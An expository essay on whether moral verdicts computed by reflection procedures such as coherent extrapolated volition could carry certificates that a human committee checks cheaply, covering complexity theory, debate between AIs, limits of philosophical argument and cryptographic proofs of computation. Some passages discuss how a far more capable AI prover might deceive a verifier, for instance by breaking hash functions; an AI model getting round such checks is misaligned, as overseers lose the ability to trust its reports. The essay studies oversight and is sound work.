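# Whether computed moral conclusions can be checked more easily than they are produced

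## Idealized reflection and the idea of a checkable certificate

Idealized reflection is what a person or group would conclude if they had more knowledge, time and consistency. Some writers on artificial intelligence want a very capable computer to work out what people would value after such reflection, and an AI to then act on the answer. The verdict of a procedure like this is the moral conclusion it produces.

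The reflection behind a computed moral verdict would be too long or too hard for the people who have to live with the verdict to redo, but they might still be able to check the result. A hard sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In computer science, a certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim with much less work than producing the claim took, and computer scientists have a detailed theory of which claims have certificates. Whether a computed moral verdict could have one depends a good deal on what the certificate is supposed to establish.

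### Reflection as a target for AI

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. It starts with a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a plain sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in that sense his "volition". The proposal applies this idea to everyone. An AI starts with a readout or an approximate model of people's minds, together with whatever else it knows. It extrapolates what these people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. The AI then acts on the wishes on which the extrapolated people strongly agree.

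Yudkowsky named some of the problems he expected, including "spread", which is unpredictability in the extrapolation, and "muddle", which is self-contradiction. When these are too high, he thought the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He also meant the procedure only as a starting point, which could rewrite or replace itself if humanity turned out to want that. He noted in the essay that parts of it had gone out of date within two days.

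The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider family indirect normativity and discusses it at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*, lists it as one of four ways to give an AI acceptable motives. Another is direct specification, where programmers write the values down themselves. Under indirect normativity, they write down a procedure for finding out what is valuable, and the AI pursues the values that result. Coherent extrapolated volition is one instance. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, an option also covered in a reader's summary of the book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 13* (2020). Bostrom's rule of thumb is that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion wherever feasible, since its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. People who have no means of checking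 that opinion can do little else.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to make such a procedure precise enough to count as a mathematical definition. Its inputs are a model of one person's brain and a description of an environment in which that person can reflect for as long as it takes, with practically unlimited computing power and, if they like, a community of simulated colleagues. Its output is a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. In the forum discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano describes the output as just a number, which the AI then tries to control. He claims that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he does not claim to have solved the problem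 of controlling AI.

Nobody has to run Christiano's process, because the AI only has to reason about what the process would output. How anyone could check that reasoning is a separate hard question. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. A participant in the forum discussion imagined a definition containing only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, which is a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and an instruction to search for the data that fits. This definition would still pick out the same person and the same verdict, but an AI that had only the definition to go on could not work out from it even that torture is probably bad.

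Yudkowsky wrote that he would trust a design "only to the extent I see that it works", and his measure of "distance" bears on how much anyone could see. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person it came from. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained it to him. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Distance is therefore close to a measure of how hard it would be for Fred to check his own verdict. Yudkowsky also gives it a practical role, since he thinks a distant verdict of the form "do this" should carry much less force than an equally distant "don't".

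### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the usual standard, by which a method counts as efficient if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² (called polynomial time), and inefficient if it grows like 2^n.

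Someone can test whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first prime that divides it exactly is the twenty-third, 83, which gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone who already has the 83 can confirm that 8,051 is such a product with a single division.

The gap between twenty-three steps and one is small, but it grows quickly with larger numbers. Suppose a 200-digit number is the product of two 100-digit primes. Checking the two factors by school multiplication takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in an instant. Finding them by trial division requires trying every prime below the smaller factor, and there are more than 10^96 of them. At a billion billion divisions a second, the search would take about 10^78 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Far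 better methods exist, but Aaronson puts the fastest known one at roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-digit number, which is still inefficient, compared with n² or better for multiplication. Most of the cryptography on the internet depends on that difference.

The theory has names for the parts of this transaction. The party that supplies the 83 is the prover. It is strong, because it has done the search, and nobody has to trust it. The party that does the division is the verifier. The 83 is a witness, the simplest kind of certificate. A good check needs two properties:

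- Completeness: if the claim is true, some witness will pass the check.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, nothing the prover sends will pass.

The number 8,053 is prime, so if a prover claims that it splits into smaller factors, any candidate factor it sends will leave a remainder when the verifier divides. The verifier does not need to know how the prover chose the candidate. When a check involves chance, as in many of the more powerful protocols, soundness is weaker and means that a false claim gets through only with some small probability.

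NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that a verifier can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a verifier that can solve the problem alone doesn't need a witness. NP requires witnesses only for "yes" answers, so if the verifier receives none, the claim may be false, or the prover may just have failed to find one.

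Arguments, like numbers, can be easier to check than to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. Checking a proposed proof is mechanical. Finding one by brute force means going through all 2^n strings of that length, and Aaronson notes that at n = 1,000 the universe would decay long before the search ended. Gödel saw that with a fast method, a machine could take over the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions.

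In modern terms, asking whether such a method exists is asking whether P equals NP. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that the two classes differ, and Aaronson thinks this is reasonable. He suggests that if they were equal, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. But no one has proved that P ≠ NP, and the general belief that finding a solution is harder than checking one depends on that conjecture.

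The conjecture that P ≠ NP also concerns worst cases. If it is true, no efficient method solves every instance of the hardest problems in NP, but many single instances are still easy. For example, 8,052 is even, so finding its first factor takes no search. Factoring in general could also turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. We therefore can't infer from the conjecture that the answer to a particular moral question is easier to check than to find, and would need an argument about that question to show it.

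### What a certificate of a moral verdict could establish

Suppose a reflection procedure uses models of 1,000 citizens to decide whether the law should ban octopus farming, license it or leave it alone. After the equivalent of several centuries of discussion, the procedure ranks banning above licensing, licensing above leaving it alone, and banning above leaving it alone. The verdict is that octopus farming ought to be banned. The machine that ran the procedure is the prover, and the verifier is a parliamentary committee with ordinary computers and a few weeks to check the verdict.

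The machine might offer a certificate of execution, which would convince the committee that the specified procedure, run on those 1,000 models, really does give "ban", and that nobody tampered with the run. This would be useful, but it would not show whether the models resemble the citizens or whether the procedure counts as reflection. Yudkowsky illustrates the second gap with a process that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Someone could label this process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic", and a certificate could correctly show that it ran as specified, even though it has nothing to do with Fred's reflection.

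Design choices in a simulation of idealized reflection can be hard to spot. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of why we sympathize with others. Its author thinks the verdict may depend heavily on such choices and on how many years the simulation runs. If so, two committees that chose differently could receive opposite verdicts about octopuses, each with a valid certificate of execution.

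A certificate of a property would establish that the verdict meets a condition the committee can state formally. One modest condition is that the ranking contains no circle. The witness is the list "ban, license, leave alone", and the committee checks that each of the three pairwise comparisons ranks the option higher on the list first. Twenty options would require 190 comparisons, which the committee could still check in an afternoon. A certificate of execution does not establish this property, because a procedure can run exactly as specified and still put banning above licensing, licensing above leaving alone, and leaving alone above banning, which is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense. Nor does a certificate of the property establish that the procedure was run, since anyone can write down a consistent list of three options without doing any reflection.

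Other properties are much harder to certify. A commenter on Oleg Trott's forum post *Alignment* lists many objections to extrapolated volition, including that people's conclusions may depend on accidents such as their mood when they first heard an argument. So the committee might want to know that the citizens would have reached "ban" whatever order they heard the arguments in. Twenty arguments can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. A single order that leads to a different verdict would be enough to refute the claim, but there is no obvious short certificate showing that every order leads to the same one.

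The committee would most like a certificate showing that octopus farming really ought to be banned. Coherence cannot provide one, because the reverse ranking, with leaving the farms alone first and banning them last, passes the check for circles just as easily, and the two rankings cannot both be right. When the task is to factor 8,051, everybody agrees in advance that a right answer is two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051, and the test does not depend on how anyone found them. Nobody has written down a comparable test for "ought to be banned".

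*Normative extrapolated volition*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the theory, describes a view of ethics on which asking what is right means asking for the output of a certain logical function, the one that extrapolates our own present way of making decisions. If that view is true, a certificate that this function was executed correctly would also certify that its conclusion is right, which would partly close the gap between execution and correctness. The committee would still need some reason to believe that the machine runs that function and not a similar one, and no record of the run, however well certified, can provide one.

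The remaining option is to have a person judge the verdict. Debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers before a human judge, is one way to do this, and Yudkowsky's idea of a human "Last Judge" over the outcome is another. The judge's acceptance then replaces the missing test. Soundness therefore depends on psychology as much as mathematics, since the check is sound only if people reject wrong moral claims even when a very capable arguer defends them.

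## How many rounds of argument a moral question needs

Suppose the parliamentary committee has to test the claim that licensing octopus farms is permissible. It could hear only one argument in favour, or also invite objections, or then let the defenders answer them, and so on. The appropriate test depends on what "permissible" means, and some meanings make the claim much harder to certify than others.

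### From one argument to many rounds

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort questions by the number of rounds of challenge they need. They replace the human judge with an idealized one, H, which can be any method that reads a question and the statements of two opposing sides and answers yes or no in polynomial time. The table below applies their classification to the octopus case and adds a row for coNP. In the table, q is the claim about licensing, x is an argument for it, y is an objection and z is a reply, while ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The length of each message is at most polynomial in the length of q.

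| "Licensing is permissible" means | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can see that it is, unaided | H(q) | P |
| There is an argument the judge accepts | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| No objection succeeds | ∀y H(q, y) | coNP |
| There is an argument that no objection defeats | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| There is an argument such that every objection has a reply | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
| The same, with more rounds for larger questions | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) | PSPACE |

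On the NP reading, a persuasive argument is a witness, as 83 was for 8,051. But a judge who hears only one side at a time may accept an argument for licensing and later accept one against it, so the same policy would count as both permissible and impermissible. Mathematics avoids this problem as long as its axioms are consistent, because no statement then has both a proof and a disproof.

coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. If "permissible" means that no objection succeeds, one successful objection shows that licensing is impermissible, but the defenders have nothing comparable to hand over. The claim that citizens would reach "ban" whatever order they heard twenty arguments in has the same shape. A judge who wanted to confirm directly that no objection succeeds would have to go through all of them, and there are 2^1000 possible messages of 1,000 bits,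 which is only about 125 characters of text. There might be some cleverer witness that covers all the objections at once. Most complexity theorists think that some problems in coNP have no such witnesses, but nobody has proved it.

The order of the quantifiers matters from the fourth row on. Suppose the defenders of octopus farming have three arguments: farms bring jobs, farmed octopus replaces octopus caught in the wild, and welfare rules prevent suffering. The critics have three objections: other industries could bring the jobs, farmed octopuses eat wild fish, and nobody knows how to keep octopuses without distress. Each objection defeats only one argument. A defender who hears the critics' objection first can therefore always choose an argument that survives it (∀y ∃x holds), but a defender who must choose first loses, because no argument survives all three objections (∃x ∀y fails).

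A third round can reverse this. If the critics bring up the wild fish, the defenders can reply that the farms will use waste from canneries. If every objection to the second argument had a reply like that, licensing would be permissible on the Σ₃P reading and impermissible on the Σ₂P reading, even though the facts and the judge were the same.

Classes with a fixed number of alternations between ∃ and ∀ make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the class is PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The computer can explore the possible exchanges one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. Twenty messages of 1,000 bits each take up 20,000 bits plus some bookkeeping, although there are 2^20,000 possible exchanges. Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy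 differ. If P equalled NP, every level would equal P.

Irving and colleagues use a debate about a holiday to illustrate why several rounds are needed. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could have felt certain of Bali after the second message and certain of Alaska after the third. The debate therefore ends when one debater gives up trying to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels certain. According to the paper's main theorem, debates of this kind can answer any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, provided both debaters play perfectly.

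### Dai's case that philosophy may have no last round

A committee that knew which row of the table its question belonged to would know how many rounds of argument to hear. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety and philosophy for many years, doubts that philosophy as a whole belongs to any row with a fixed number of rounds. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) he calls philosophy "the opposite of math". A proof settles a mathematical dispute, so mathematics is like NP, though in practice finding and repairing flaws in the proof may take a couple of extra rounds. In philosophy, people keep proposing ideas, arguments, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments, potentially with no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

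Dai has two reasons for this. First, people have worked on some philosophical problems for hundreds or thousands of years without a final solution. Second, philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, slow but not limited to any subject. A method that can solve every problem in a very large class has to be able to solve the hardest ones, so he expects philosophy to have high complexity by any measure, including the number of rounds of debate.

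His picture of mathematics needs a qualification. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, so some disputes can't be settled by a proof within the system. Proofs also have no general limit on length. Mathematics is like NP only for questions like the one Gödel put to von Neumann, which ask whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. But a full formal proof does end a dispute in mathematics, and nobody has found anything that does the same in philosophy.

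One commenter on the essay suggested why, describing philosophy as "weakly verifiable argumentation". A mathematical proof breaks down into steps from agreed axioms, and checking each step takes a small, constant amount of work. Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps. Somebody may later find an argument against any step, somebody else may undermine that argument, and so on. The commenter thought a philosophical problem would become a mathematical one if people found suitable axioms for it, which may eventually happen to all of philosophy or may never happen in practice.

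The philosopher Timothy Williamson sees much less of a divide. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) reports his view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics and computer science. But a science can lack anything like a proof that ends its disputes, as physics does. To answer Dai on this point, a follower of Williamson would have to show that philosophical arguments can be checked step by step.

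"No fixed number of rounds" could also mean three different things. On the weakest reading, for any number you pick, some question needs more rounds than that, but every question might still settle after a number of rounds that we could calculate beforehand, as in PSPACE. A worse possibility is that every question settles eventually but nobody can calculate a limit on when. Worse still, some questions might never settle. Dai's historical evidence fits all three readings, and it also fits the possibility that philosophers just work slowly. His argument from generality concerns the hardest problems, so the octopus question might still need only three rounds.

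Another commenter objected to the argument from generality itself, saying that the task of philosophy is to find out how to solve such problems, and that the difficulty of the hardest one doesn't measure how hard that task is. Dai himself would rather spend philosophical effort on finding faster methods than on single questions, as philosophers did when they turned natural philosophy into science. He thinks that finding a method for philosophy as a whole may also be very hard, and that it has only a small chance of success before somebody builds a very capable AI.

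### Answers that may change later

Dai's comparison of philosophy to a General Turing Machine concerns the middle reading, on which questions settle at a time nobody can calculate. Schmidhuber describes this machine in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). An ordinary theoretical computer gives its answer and halts, but a General Turing Machine may run forever and edit what it has already written. It solves a problem if, after finitely many edits, its output is the right answer and never changes again. There may be no way to calculate how long that will take. Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, since people keep revising their views as new arguments arrive and never really know when they have reached the right answer.

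Schmidhuber's example is the question of whether a given program ever halts, which no ordinary method can answer for all programs. His machine writes "no" and starts running the program. If the program halts, the machine changes the "no" to "yes", so the answer is wrong for at most a finite time. If the program never halts, the "no" is right from the start, but an observer will never be able to tell.

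The idea goes back to two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) called a problem "solved in the limit" if a method that keeps guessing forever eventually settles on the same correct guess. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) let a procedure change its answer any finite number of times, without requiring that anyone could tell when it had finished. If we always accept the latest answer, we make finitely many mistakes and end up right, but, he noted, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

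To apply this to reflection, let v(t) be the view that a reflection procedure holds about licensing at stage t, with 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "impermissible". Two claims about the procedure are easy to confuse:

- The view it holds at stage s is stable: ∀t ≥ s, v(t) = v(s).
- It finally settles on "permissible": ∃s ∀t ≥ s, v(t) = 1.

If a procedure later changes its verdict, the claim that the verdict was stable is false, and the record of the run up to that change is a finite certificate of this. But no finite stretch of agreement proves the claim true. If the record shows "permissible" at every stage up to a million, it fits a procedure that gives that verdict forever and also one that switches at stage 1,000,001. A verifier who sees only the record and accepts the claim for the first procedure must also accept it for the second, where it is false, so the check isn't sound.

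The claim about where the procedure finally settles is harder to check. Even a change to "impermissible" doesn't refute it, because the procedure may change back.

A commenter on Dai's essay wrote that philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief for 2,300 years before Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. He was discussing how rarely philosophers agree, but his example is also relevant to how many rounds of argument a question needs.

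The verifier might do better with the procedure's program as well as its record, since some programs plainly stop revising their answer at a certain stage. But no system of certificates can cover every case. For any program p, we can build a procedure that first answers "permissible", runs p one step per stage, and switches permanently to "impermissible" if p halts. Its first answer is therefore stable exactly when p never halts.

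If every true claim of stability had a finite certificate that a computer could check, and no false claim had one, we could find out whether any given program halts. We would run the program and, between steps, test possible certificates of stability one at a time, shortest first. Eventually the program would halt or we would find a valid certificate. But no method can decide halting for all programs, so some stable verdicts have no such certificate.

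The result is about the class of all procedures, so one particular reflection procedure could still come with a proof that its verdict is stable. The proof would have to rule out every future argument that could change the verdict. That seems unlikely to be possible if the designers meant the procedure to stay open to any good argument.

Finding out whether a procedure ever settles on an answer can be even harder. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine this correctly for all General Turing Machines, even if it may revise its answer finitely many times.

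Putnam also showed that his procedures can answer exactly those questions for which both "yes" and "no" can take the form ∃a ∀b R(a, b), where a and b range over all whole numbers and R is something a computer can decide. These formulas look like the ones in the table, except that a and b can be any length. Some questions need more than this. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating the limit operation produces the higher levels of this unlimited hierarchy. Reflection might need such a repetition if the citizens also had to reflect without end on which standards of reflection to use, and each answer about octopuses depended on the standards they finally settled on.

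According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock distinguished reasons to believe the opposite of a conclusion from reasons to doubt that the premises support it. If some people defend licensing octopus farms, a study that finds distress in farmed octopuses would be a reason of the first kind against their view, and news that a farm paid for their welfare report would be one of the second. A conclusion is warranted if an "ultimately undefeated" argument supports it. Pollock's paper *Justification and Defeat* describes warrant as "justification in the limit", when all possible relevant reasoning is complete. In contrast, what a person is justified in believing at a given time depends only on the reasoning done so far. A committee can inspect that reasoning, but warrant also depends on arguments that nobody has made yet.

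### What stopping rules and length limits cost

A real committee eventually needs an answer, so it could stop the procedure at a fixed stage T and act on v(T). This is a finite computation, which avoids the difficulty about limits. But v(T) is only the view reached at stage T, and somebody has to defend the choice of T.

Waiting until a view has held for a long time doesn't guarantee that it is final. A procedure could start with "permissible" and switch its answer at stages 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on forever. A committee that stops once a view has held for 5,000 stages would get "impermissible", at about stage 6,000. One that waits for 20,000 stages of agreement would get "permissible", at about stage 30,000. Neither answer is final, because this procedure never settles on one. Long agreement is evidence of stability only if we have some reason to think that the procedure won't keep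 switching at longer and longer intervals.

Another remedy is to limit how often the procedure may change its answer. Putnam thought it obviously better to have such a limit, but he showed that it excludes some questions that unlimited trial and error can answer. If the same limit of k changes applies to every input, a procedure can answer only questions built with "and", "or" and "not" from claims with finite witnesses.

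Even with a limit on how often a procedure can change its conclusion, certificates exist only for some runs. Suppose the octopus procedure is known to change its conclusion at most three times. A record that includes the third change certifies that the conclusion after it is final. If the record shows only two changes, a third may still come, however long the committee waits. The committee would also need a proof that three is the limit before it could treat any record as a certificate.

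Limiting the length of the arguments has a stronger effect. No mechanical method can decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable, but Aaronson points out that the question becomes decidable if the proof is limited to n symbols, as Gödel proposed. Similarly, if the committee allows only an argument, an objection and a reply of 1,000 bits each, there are 2^3,000 possible exchanges, or about 10^903. The question then has a definite answer, which a computer could in principle find by checking them all.

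Nobody could carry out that search, and limiting the rounds doesn't by itself provide a short witness. The committee can instead let strong opponents choose which line of argument to follow, as in debate. The judge can have little work to do even when the debate is long, though the debaters still have to find the right arguments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript a judge needs to look up grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

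Limiting objections to 125 characters also makes the claim much weaker, since it changes "no objection succeeds" to "no objection of up to 125 characters succeeds". A 300-page study of pain in octopuses, for example, doesn't fit. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because debaters can split a long argument into parts, as Irving and colleagues note. One debater states what the first half establishes, the other chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until a single step is left. This works when the conclusion of each half is short enough to state. It's less clear that it works for an argument whose force depends on weighing hundreds of considerations together.

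### Agreement among better and better models

One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay proposed a way around the missing last round. He didn't see how we could ever know that we had "solved" metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works, so he suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning. Their conclusions could be compared with each other and with human reasoning held back for testing. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, we could gain confidence in them and choose an action that most of them rated well. Their answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable. He was optimistic that this would give good results fairly early, though he admitted that his optimism was not well justified.

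Dai answered that such a project could easily miss errors nobody knew to test for. All the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without our noticing, because we would not yet have realized that those problems exist. He accepted that the approach could lead to good outcomes but thought it much riskier than coming to understand philosophy as well as we understand mathematics or science, or than giving excellent researchers and philosophers a safe environment with no time pressure.

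Dai's reply raises the problem of stability again, with successive models in place of successive stages. Even if ten models agree, the eleventh may not. If the models were trained on the same human writing, they may also share its blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than their number suggests. But the proposal only requires showing that an action isn't disastrous, and Dai's reply doesn't rule out that this is much easier than showing which view reflection would settle on.

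His essay also gives a more specific reason to expect models to go wrong. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how one does both. Machine learning might capture evaluation quite well. Proposing ideas and arguments is harder to learn because there is so little data, and the hidden state is harder still because nobody can observe it. A model could therefore agree with philosophers on every argument they have recorded and still diverge from them later.

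Understanding philosophy well enough to trust a procedure may not be a shortcut either. Another commenter argued that to believe that a computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, we would already need to know a great deal about that problem or the wider class it belongs to. Dai replied that the class may be easier to understand than the problem. For example, someone who knew a good theory of decision-making could program an AI with it, and the AI could then solve a complicated decision problem that the programmer hardly understood.

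## Certifying that a reflection procedure was carried out

If the octopus procedure is a complete program and the machine has run it, the claim to be checked is purely mathematical. It is that this program, given these 1,000 models, outputs "ban". The committee could confirm this by running the program again, but that would take as long as the first run. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have looked for faster ways to check such claims, a field now called verifiable computation.

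A verifier can't reliably check a computation by repeating a random sample of its steps, because one false step can change the verdict. If a run has 10^18 steps and one is false, a verifier that rechecks a million of them has a one in a trillion chance of finding it. Better methods first re-encode the computation so that a single false step affects most of the places where the verifier might look.

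### Checking a sum without adding it up

Many of these methods rely on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. Suppose a prover claims that the numbers 2, 5, 4 and 1 add up to 12. We can label them with two bits, as g(0,0) = 2, g(0,1) = 5, g(1,0) = 4 and g(1,1) = 1. The formula g(x, y) = 2 + 2x + 3y − 6xy gives these four values, and it also gives a value for any other x and y. It is a low-degree extension of the list, meaning a polynomial with small exponents that agrees with the list wherever the list has an entry. The check then runs as follows:

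1. The prover adds up over y, leaves x open and sends the result, g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 7 − 2x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 7 and 5, and the verifier checks that they add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks x at random from 0 to 100, say 10. The formula gives −13, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = −13.
3. The prover sends g(10, y) = 22 − 57y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 22 and −35, which do add up to −13.
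4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which the prover's formula gives −206. It works out g(10,4) for itself, also gets −206, and accepts.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 13 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 7 − x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 possible choices of x. For any other choice, the prover has to defend another false claim, and the verifier's own calculation exposes it unless the prover is lucky in the second round. The prover's total chance of deceiving the verifier is at most 2/101. Real protocols use much larger number systems, which makes the chance negligible.

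With four numbers, the protocol saves no work. A list of 2^30 numbers, about a billion, takes only thirty rounds with a little arithmetic in each. But at the end the verifier still has to compute g at a random point, and that value depends on every number in the list.

### From the verdict back to the inputs

In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solve this problem by having the prover supply the last value and then prove it correct. They represent the computation as a circuit of S gates in d layers. The first layer is the input, of length n, and each gate does one simple operation on two values from the layer before it.

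The prover first claims a verdict, which is the output of the final layer. Any value of a layer's low-degree extension is a weighted sum over that layer's gates, and each gate depends on two gates in the layer before. A sum-check therefore reduces a claim about one layer to claims about two points in the extension of the previous layer, and a short further exchange merges those two claims into one. The prover and verifier repeat this, layer by layer, until they reach the input. The verifier has the input, so it can compute the last value itself. If the verdict is false, the prover's last claim will almost always be false too, and the verifier will find that it doesn't match the computed value.

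The verifier never computes the layers in between. It still needs to know how the gates connect, but a circuit of this size is too large for it to read. If the circuit has a short description, the prover can work out the connections and use a simpler version of the same protocol to prove that it did so correctly.

A single run of the protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and forty independent runs reduce this to about one in a trillion. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, which matters when the prover may be far more capable than the committee.

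The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, however, and reflection may need many. A computer can process a million survey answers in parallel in a few layers, but in a discussion each reply depends on the one before. Suppose the citizens' reflection takes S = 10^18 gates. With d = 1,000 layers, d × log₂ S is about 60,000. With d = 10^15 layers, it is about 6 × 10^16, or one-seventeenth of the whole computation, and the actual formula has larger powers and constants that could eliminate that saving.

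### Certificates in a single file

In the early 1990s, Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed methods that avoid this dependence on depth. The prover encodes a record of the computation as a probabilistically checkable proof, a redundant format in which any false claim leaves errors in a large share of the places a verifier might check. The prover then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short hash remains, and sends that hash to the verifier. The verifier picks a few random positions, and the prover reveals those entries along with the hashes that connect them to the final one. With 2^40 entries and 32-byte hashes, connecting each entry takes 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The prover can't alter the record after learning which positions were picked, because any alteration would change the final hash.

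Micali also removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover computes the "random" positions by hashing its own earlier message, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. Modern versions are called SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of how a developer trained a language model, describes a version that also reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. With it, the machine could keep the citizens' brain models private and publish only a hash of them.

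In the table below, poly means "at most some fixed power of" and polylog means "at most some fixed power of the logarithm of". T is the number of steps in the computation.

| | Prover's work | Verifier's work | Length of the messages | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | poly(S) | n · poly(d, log S) | d · polylog(S) | any prover |
| Micali | poly(T) | close to n | polylog(T) | provers with limited computing power |

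The last column shows why a SNARK is called an "argument" and not a "proof". A prover could cheat if it could find two different records with the same hash. For a good 32-byte hash, finding them takes about 2^128 attempts by the best known general method, so a faster computer wouldn't be enough. But a very capable AI might find a weakness in the hash function that people have missed, and if P equalled NP, every such function would be breakable. Goldwasser and colleagues also point to serious doubts about whether any actual hash function has all the properties that Micali's security proof assumes of an idealized one. A committee that wants a certificate for a very deep computation therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee.

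### What proofs about neural networks cost

If the models of the citizens were neural networks, the machine would have to prove a network's output many times. Most published measurements concern small language models such as Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023), which has seven billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove Llama-2-7B's output. The proof was 183 kB long and took 2.36 seconds to check.

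*DiFR* (2025) cites longer times. Another system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for the same model. For the 13-billion-parameter version, zkLLM took 986 seconds to generate its commitments and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through the network. At those rates, a 2,000-token text would take about 23 days for the commitments and another 18 for the proofs.

*NanoZK* (2026) shortens proving time by proving each layer of the network separately, so that many machines can work at once. It uses hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input, and each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a protocol that requires less computation and reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking the proof takes 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 3.4 MB, and checking only some of the neurons can miss a false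 value elsewhere.

These methods are far too slow to certify centuries of discussion. If each of the 1,000 simulated citizens produced 10,000 tokens a day for 300 years, the total would be about 1.1 trillion tokens. At 2,646 seconds per token, generating the proofs would take about 92 million years on one such system, or 92 years on a million of them. If the committee had to check a separate proof for every token, at 2.36 seconds each, it would need about 82,000 years. The prover can instead check the separate proofs itself and then prove that it did so, which leaves the committee with one short proof to check. Faster proof systems or a very large amount of hardware could make generating the proofs feasible.

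### Whether it was the right program

The mathematics of these certificates is the same whatever the program is for. In *NanoZK*, for example, the verifier compares a hash of the network's weights with the one the provider announced. This shows that the provider used the network it said it would use, but not that the network is any good.

Suppose a bug makes the octopus program count the first 500 citizens twice. The machine can still execute the program correctly and produce a valid certificate. Programmers could also write a formal specification and prove that the code meets it, which would catch the bug if the specification requires counting each citizen once. But nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a program that carries out good reflection.

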